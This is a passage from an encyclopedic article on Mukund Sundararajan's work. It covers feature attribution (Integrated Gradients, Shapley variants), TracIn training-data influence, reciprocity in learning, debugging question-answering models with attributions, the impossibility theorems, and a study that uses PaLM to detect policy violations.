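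They also criticised Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. For the product of three inputs that each go from 0 to 1, Deep SHAP gives shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network starts by multiplying the first two inputs, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it starts with the last two. Baseline Shapley, applied to the whole function at once, gives each input a third.

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when they use the same baseline, because Baseline Shapley averages over the orders in which features are switched from their baseline values to their input values, as the Shapley–Shubik method does. For F = xy² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients attributes 1/3 to x and 2/3 to y, while Baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each.

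Sundararajan and Najmi gave each method its own set of axioms, though both sets include Linearity, Dummy, Symmetry and Affine Scale Invariance. Baseline Shapley adds Demand Monotonicity, which requires that raising a feature not reduce its attribution if the output never falls as that feature rises. Integrated Gradients adds Proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with values of 5 and 1, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

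Sundararajan and Najmi also found it unclear what Lundberg's version of SHAP for decision trees assumes about the data. In a footnote, they report an email from Lundberg saying that it uses "the distribution generated by the tree". They acknowledge that Baseline Shapley has the usual drawback of needing a baseline, but they see an advantage in being able to choose one. For example, an explanation for a rejected loan applicant can use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that it covers only things the applicant could change.

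A separate criticism applies to every version. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that an explanation of a logistic model can target the log-odds, the probability or the final decision. Suppose an applicant's log-odds start at −3.5, a good credit history adds 3, a steady job adds 1, and the lender approves anyone above zero. The credit history accounts for three quarters of the change in log-odds but half of the decision, because approval needs both the credit history and the job.

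Later theory supports the point about missing features. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the Shapley–Taylor index also assigns zero to unused features under one treatment of missing features but not under the conditional one. Even so, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the uniqueness argument, introducing Shapley values as the only attribution method with four desirable properties.

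### TracIn

A wrong prediction may come from bad training data, and attributions to inputs do not show which training examples caused it. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), Garima, Liu and colleagues, including Sundararajan, introduced TracIn, which estimates how much a training example raised or lowered the model's loss on a given test example. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Training lowers it by repeatedly moving the model's weights a small step against the gradient of the loss on some training examples.

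The ideal version of TracIn measures the test example's loss before and after every training step and credits the change to the training example used in that step. The credits add up to the total fall in loss over training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls TracIn the Integrated Gradients of training examples. TracIn follows the path the weights took during training instead of a straight line between two inputs.

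The ideal version requires knowing the test example in advance, and real training uses many examples per step. The practical version therefore uses checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′).

Here z is the training example, z′ the test example, wᵢ the weights at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Both gradients are of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights. Their dot product is positive when a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on z′.

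A model with a single weight w shows why this works. Suppose w starts at 0, the loss is half the squared distance from w to a target, and the targets are 1 for the training example and 2 for the test example. The gradients are −1 and −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts that the test loss will fall by 0.2. The training step moves w to 0.1, and the test loss falls by 0.195, from 2 to 1.805.

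Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They mislabelled 10% of the training images, then ranked the whole training set by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. A mislabelled image tends to score highly because little else in the data supports its label. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Two earlier methods, influence functions and representer points, found fewer than half of them in the first 20% of their rankings.

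This shows that TracIn is useful for cleaning data, but it is weak evidence that the method can trace one example's effect on another, because the ranking scores each example only by its influence on itself. When z and z′ are the same, the formula reduces to the squared size of a single gradient.

TracIn also measures something different from influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one example were removed and the model retrained. If the data contain two copies of an example, removing one may change nothing even though together they mattered, whereas TracIn credits both. Influence functions also require inverting the Hessian, a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of weights, while TracIn needs only gradients.

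### Tracing what language models learned

Even gradients take a lot of computation for large models, so researchers often used only the last layer's weights. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022), which Sundararajan co-wrote, found that this worked badly. Nearly every training example changes the last layer's weights, often in opposite directions. The individual influences are large but mostly cancel out, which makes it hard to tell which examples mattered.

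They proposed using the first layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word. A text has a gradient in that layer only for the words it contains, so the calculation reduces to a sum over the words that two texts share. The sum still reflects context, because the gradient passes back through all the later layers. The word "not" scored 0.34 between two sentences that both used it to express dislike, but −0.05 when one of the sentences used it in "not only".

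Yeh and colleagues tested influence more directly by deleting training examples and retraining the model. For a model that detects toxic comments, they removed the 10 to 100 most helpful of 50,000 examples. The model's score for the correct label fell by an average of 0.100 when they used the first layer to choose the examples, and by 0.013 when they used the last layer. They caution in a footnote that the explanation may not hold for models that generate text.

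Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, disputed the general rule. They added wrong labels to eight language tasks, removed the 30% of examples that each method ranked lowest, and retrained four models. The first layer worked best for TracIn on the smallest model, but early and middle attention layers, which combine information between words, usually did better in larger models. The amount of cancellation in a layer hardly predicted how useful that layer was. They confirmed that the last layer does poorly when scores are averaged. When each test example instead voted on which training examples to drop, the last layer rose from twelfth place to joint first for TracIn on Mistral 7B. For Llama-3.2 1B, no method beat removing examples at random.

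Finding the source of a particular fact is even harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each answer from. In one task, TracIn found fewer than 35% of the right documents. The two best gradient methods did well when each fact appeared in one document, but one of them fell from about 90% to below 10% when each fact appeared in fifty. Simple word matching did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

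Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. Only a few words in a document convey the fact, and averaging over the whole text obscures their effect. The usual loss also has almost no gradient for words that the model already predicts confidently, a problem much like the levelling-off that led to Integrated Gradients. They changed the loss to remove this effect and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document. In one experiment, the two changes together raised the success rate of a plain product of gradients from 1% to 100%, while either change alone gave 35% or less.

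Later methods still use TracIn's product of gradients, with modifications. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) examines one of them, LESS, which is used to choose fine-tuning data. LESS keeps the sum over checkpoints but compares only the directions of the gradients, so that long answers do not dominate. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests a similar comparison without the sum over checkpoints and finds that it needs by far the least computation of the methods tested.

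Other researchers have replaced the approach. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues adjust a model towards and away from its own output and measure how the losses on training texts change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a language model with a search for training texts similar in meaning to its output. The search does not estimate whether those texts caused the output.

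### Reciprocity

People supply data to recommendation systems and also use the recommendations. In *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022), Sundararajan and Walid Krichene asked whether each person's benefit matches their contribution. They measured influence as reduction in loss. A person's inflow is the total influence of other people's training data on that person's predictions, and their outflow is the total influence of their data on everyone else's predictions.

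A model is α-reciprocal for someone if the ratio of the two flows lies between α and 1/α. An α of 1 means the flows match exactly, and α is 0 if one flow is positive and the other negative. Reciprocity still allows heavy users to give and receive far more than light users.

Sundararajan and Krichene proved that, with TracIn as the measure of influence, everyone's expected inflow equals their expected outflow if the training data and later uses come from the same distribution and each training step uses fresh, independent examples. The proof relies on the symmetry of TracIn's formula, because swapping the training and test examples leaves the product of gradients unchanged. The balance therefore results partly from their choice of measure.

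They tested it on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people, split at random into training data and later uses. Averaged over ten splits, three quarters of the people had a reciprocity of at least 0.48, and the correlation between inflow and outflow was 0.97. Everyone benefited from other people's data, but 11.1% had a negative outflow, meaning their ratings made predictions for other people slightly worse.

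Three quarters of people reached at least 0.76 on the diabetes dataset and 0.93 on the breast cancer dataset. Measuring influence by removing a person's data and retraining gave lower and much noisier figures, 0.36 and 0.48. That measure was too noisy to use for the film ratings.

The balance fails for people who join late, since they benefit from earlier data and contribute little. It can also fail if training caps the size of gradients, a common way to protect privacy. Training for too long also weakens the balance. When Sundararajan and Krichene trained the diabetes model for 1,000 steps instead of 200, its loss on new cases rose by only about 1%, but the reciprocity figure fell from 0.76 to 0.20. They suggest that individual gradients stay large after the model has settled, so TracIn keeps assigning credit for changes that cancel out.

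## Finding faults in models, stated views and present role

A model can score well on a test set for the wrong reasons, because accidental patterns in the training data usually recur in the test data. Sundararajan's main practical argument for attribution is that it exposes such faults. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of question-answering systems.

### Words that the models ignored

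In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly, Sundararajan and Dhamdhere examined three question-answering systems, one each for images, tables and paragraphs of text. They used Integrated Gradients to attribute the systems' answers to the words of the questions. Their baseline kept the image, table or paragraph but left the question empty, so the attributions covered only the effect of the words.

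One question about a photograph was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The image system correctly answered "very", but it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". Mudrakarta and colleagues changed words that had low attributions. The system still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast the bricks were speaking.

When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "childhood", the system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. It kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from every question, but most of that came from the image, since it kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all.

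The attributions also revealed words that had too much influence. "What", "many" and "how" often ranked highest, and Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the system used them to guess the type of answer. They built phrases from such words and put them in front of the questions, where a person would hardly notice them. "In not many words" cut accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, and two similar phrases lowered it about as much. The system answered only 19% of questions correctly with all three phrases, tried one at a time. By the same measure, three phrases without influential words, such as "tell me", lowered accuracy only to 46.9%.

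The table system, called Neural Programmer, turns a question into a short program, much like a database query. It answered 33.5% of questions correctly on a set of questions about Wikipedia tables that Sundararajan had used in earlier work. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?" it chose an operation that picks the first row. Of the question's words, only "gold" counted towards that choice, and "most" counted against it. The answer was right because the table happened to list the countries in order of rank. On altered versions of the tables, its accuracy fell to 23%.

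Four added phrases, each tried before and after the question, reduced the table system's accuracy to 3.3%, compared with 27.1% for two control phrases. The comparison is uneven because four phrases have more chances than two to cause an error. But two of the four, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", alone reduced accuracy to 5.6%. Removing small words such as "a", "at" and "the" from the questions instead lowered accuracy to 28.5%. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" had triggered one of the operations, and the system answered wrongly when "at" was removed. Someone using a search box might well leave out such words and type just "top ethnicity".

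For the system that answers questions about a paragraph, Mudrakarta and colleagues studied a trick by Jia and Liang, who had fooled such systems by adding a misleading sentence to the text. One question was where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not fool the system. The word "Australia" in the question had a high attribution, and the trick worked once they replaced "New Zealand" with "Australia" and moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph. Across 1,000 cases, the trick failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, and 40% of the time otherwise.

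These experiments are better evidence for attribution than a convincing picture, because they used attributions to predict how a system would respond to new inputs and then checked those predictions. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) found a similar weakness in another image system, which changed an answer from "yellow" to "1" because of the word "many".

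### Pen marks and rainfall

In *Using Attribution to Understand Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a talk at the University of Chicago, Sundararajan described a network that predicted cancer from X-rays. It was accurate on images held back from training, but attributions to the pixels showed that it relied on doctors' barely visible pen marks rather than signs of cancer. The held-back images presumably had the same marks, which would explain why the accuracy test missed the problem. The model never went into use. Sundararajan returned to the case in a talk described in UC Irvine's *Analyzing deep neural networks using attribution* (2022). Neither abstract identifies the model or includes any figures, so the story is hard to check.

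He also helped analyse a network that predicts rainfall from sensor readings, according to an undated abstract on Google's research page for him. Conventional forecasting models encode the physics of rain, whereas this one learned only from data. The analysts first varied one reading at a time from its minimum to its maximum and checked whether the forecast changed as expected, for example whether more lightning led to a forecast of more rain. They then used attributions to see which readings, from the same place and from others, had most influenced a particular forecast. They expected a radar measure of current rainfall to matter more than surface temperature. They also applied attribution to the size of the model's error, which they thought might be new.

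They found "several interesting issues", which the abstract does not specify. They had deliberately chosen a flawed model and knew of better ones, so they did not present its faults as an argument against machine learning in weather forecasting.

### Sundararajan's view and the impossibility theorems

In the Chicago talk, Sundararajan called attributions "reductive" because they leave out most of the interactions between inputs and much of a network's non-linearity. He argued that they are still "effective at uncovering bugs" if developers use them systematically, and said that each technique takes fewer than ten lines of code.

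This view depends on people being able to recognise a bad reason. Mudrakarta and colleagues state this premise explicitly, saying that most people are good at answering questions and so know which words ought to matter. The rainfall analysis similarly relied on common knowledge about weather. Attributions should therefore help less with tasks where nobody knows what a good reason would be, such as predicting a molecular property that chemists do not yet understand.

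Mudrakarta and colleagues also suggested showing attributions to ordinary users to help them decide whether to trust an answer. Neither the abstracts of the two talks nor the question-answering paper states a position on AI risk or regulation.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some purposes attributions can be no better than guessing. One such purpose is predicting how a model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. The theorems apply to every method that satisfies Completeness and a mild form of Linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

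The difficulty can be seen in two models with a single feature x, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model outputs x. The other outputs 3x until x reaches 1/2, and 2 − x after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But a small further increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

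Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can always happen if the models are flexible enough. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, they could construct a model with both, by adjusting what it does between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline. The construction requires a baseline outside that neighbourhood and a class of models that can represent functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can. Suppose a user tries to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Then

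specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Flipping a coin gives 1/2 for both, which already reaches the limit.

Because the theorem describes the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises in trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests covered only single pixels, however, while someone looking for pen marks would examine a whole region. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

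The one-input network that motivated Integrated Gradients helps explain the disagreement. Once the network's output levels off, the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients still attributes the whole earlier rise of 1 to the input. That attribution is misleading for someone who wants to know whether a small change in the input would alter the output, since the right answer to that question is zero.

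For local questions like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. With n random trials within a distance δ of the input, the chance of detecting a response of size ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If L is 1, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting a response of 0.01 to changes of up to 0.05. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to get a chance above 90%.

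Mudrakarta and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. They used the attributions to choose which words to change, then ran the systems on the new questions to see whether their suspicion was correct. The one-at-a-time checks in the rainfall study also tested the model directly. Sundararajan mentions no such step in his account of the X-ray network, although erasing the pen marks and rerunning the network would have been a simple check.

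The theorems are therefore compatible with his claim that attributions uncover bugs, as long as developers treat an odd attribution as a reason to test the model. They are a more serious problem for anyone who takes a low attribution as proof that a model ignores a feature. The cases also do not show how many faults the attributions missed, or whether developers would have found the others without them.

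*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) includes another impossibility result, which applies even to simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones, which addresses part of what Sundararajan meant by "reductive".

### Explanations written by a language model

In 2023 Sundararajan worked on a different kind of explanation, written by the language model itself. In *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), he and his co-authors wanted to detect comments that break a website's rules without first collecting a large set of labelled examples. They used versions of Google's PaLM model and tested them on toxic comments.

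Their prompt contained the policy and a few examples. For each new comment, the model answered yes or no, explained why, cited the rule and quoted the offending words. The largest model was right 80.5% of the time, averaged over toxic and harmless comments, compared with 78.6% when the prompt asked only for yes or no.

Mittal and colleagues then improved the results with prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged. It puts a few dozen artificial tokens in front of each comment and uses labelled examples to adjust the numbers that represent those tokens. Fifty labelled comments were enough for a marked improvement, and larger sets of up to 5,000 brought gradual gains.

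The labels covered only the yes-or-no answers, but in the cases examined, whenever tuning changed an answer, the explanation changed to match. The explanations were therefore consistent with the answers, but they may not describe how the model reached them. The model wrote its answer first, and no property like Completeness ties the explanation to the calculation. In one case the model correctly classified a comment as toxic but quoted the wrong phrase as the reason.

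The examples in the prompt could also have the opposite of the intended effect. After Mittal and colleagues added an extremely abusive comment as an example of a violation, the model flagged 1,166 of 5,000 comments, down from 1,441. They concluded that the model treats examples as typical cases, so an extreme one makes milder abuse look acceptable.

They suggested accepting the model's answer when it is confident and sending uncertain cases to people. The model's score matched the average human rating fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 before tuning and 0.81 after. But removing the spaces around the formatting tags in the untuned prompt lowered the correlation to −0.09. They tested only English text and did not study people who deliberately try to evade the filter.

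Sundararajan also returned to differential privacy, which he had studied at Stanford. dblp lists two papers on it from 2023, both written with Krichene and others. One is about learning several tasks at once from unevenly distributed data, and the other is about recommendation systems.

### Present role

Sundararajan described himself as a principal research scientist and director at Google in the notice for his Chicago talk on 1 February 2021. UC Irvine listed the same position for his talk on 7 March 2022, the latest dated evidence of his title. The June 2023 policy paper also lists him at Google.

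That December, *Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on its Gemini family of AI models, listed him as a contributor. Google credited him again in 2025, for a later version of Gemini, along with Taly, Yan and Dhamdhere. The 2025 credits list more than 3,000 people in random order, without their individual roles. They also include Scott Lundberg, whose SHAP method Sundararajan had criticised, and Been Kim, a co-author of the impossibility theorems.

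Those credits are the latest confirmed evidence of his work at Google. His job title since March 2022 and his position in 2026 are unconfirmed.
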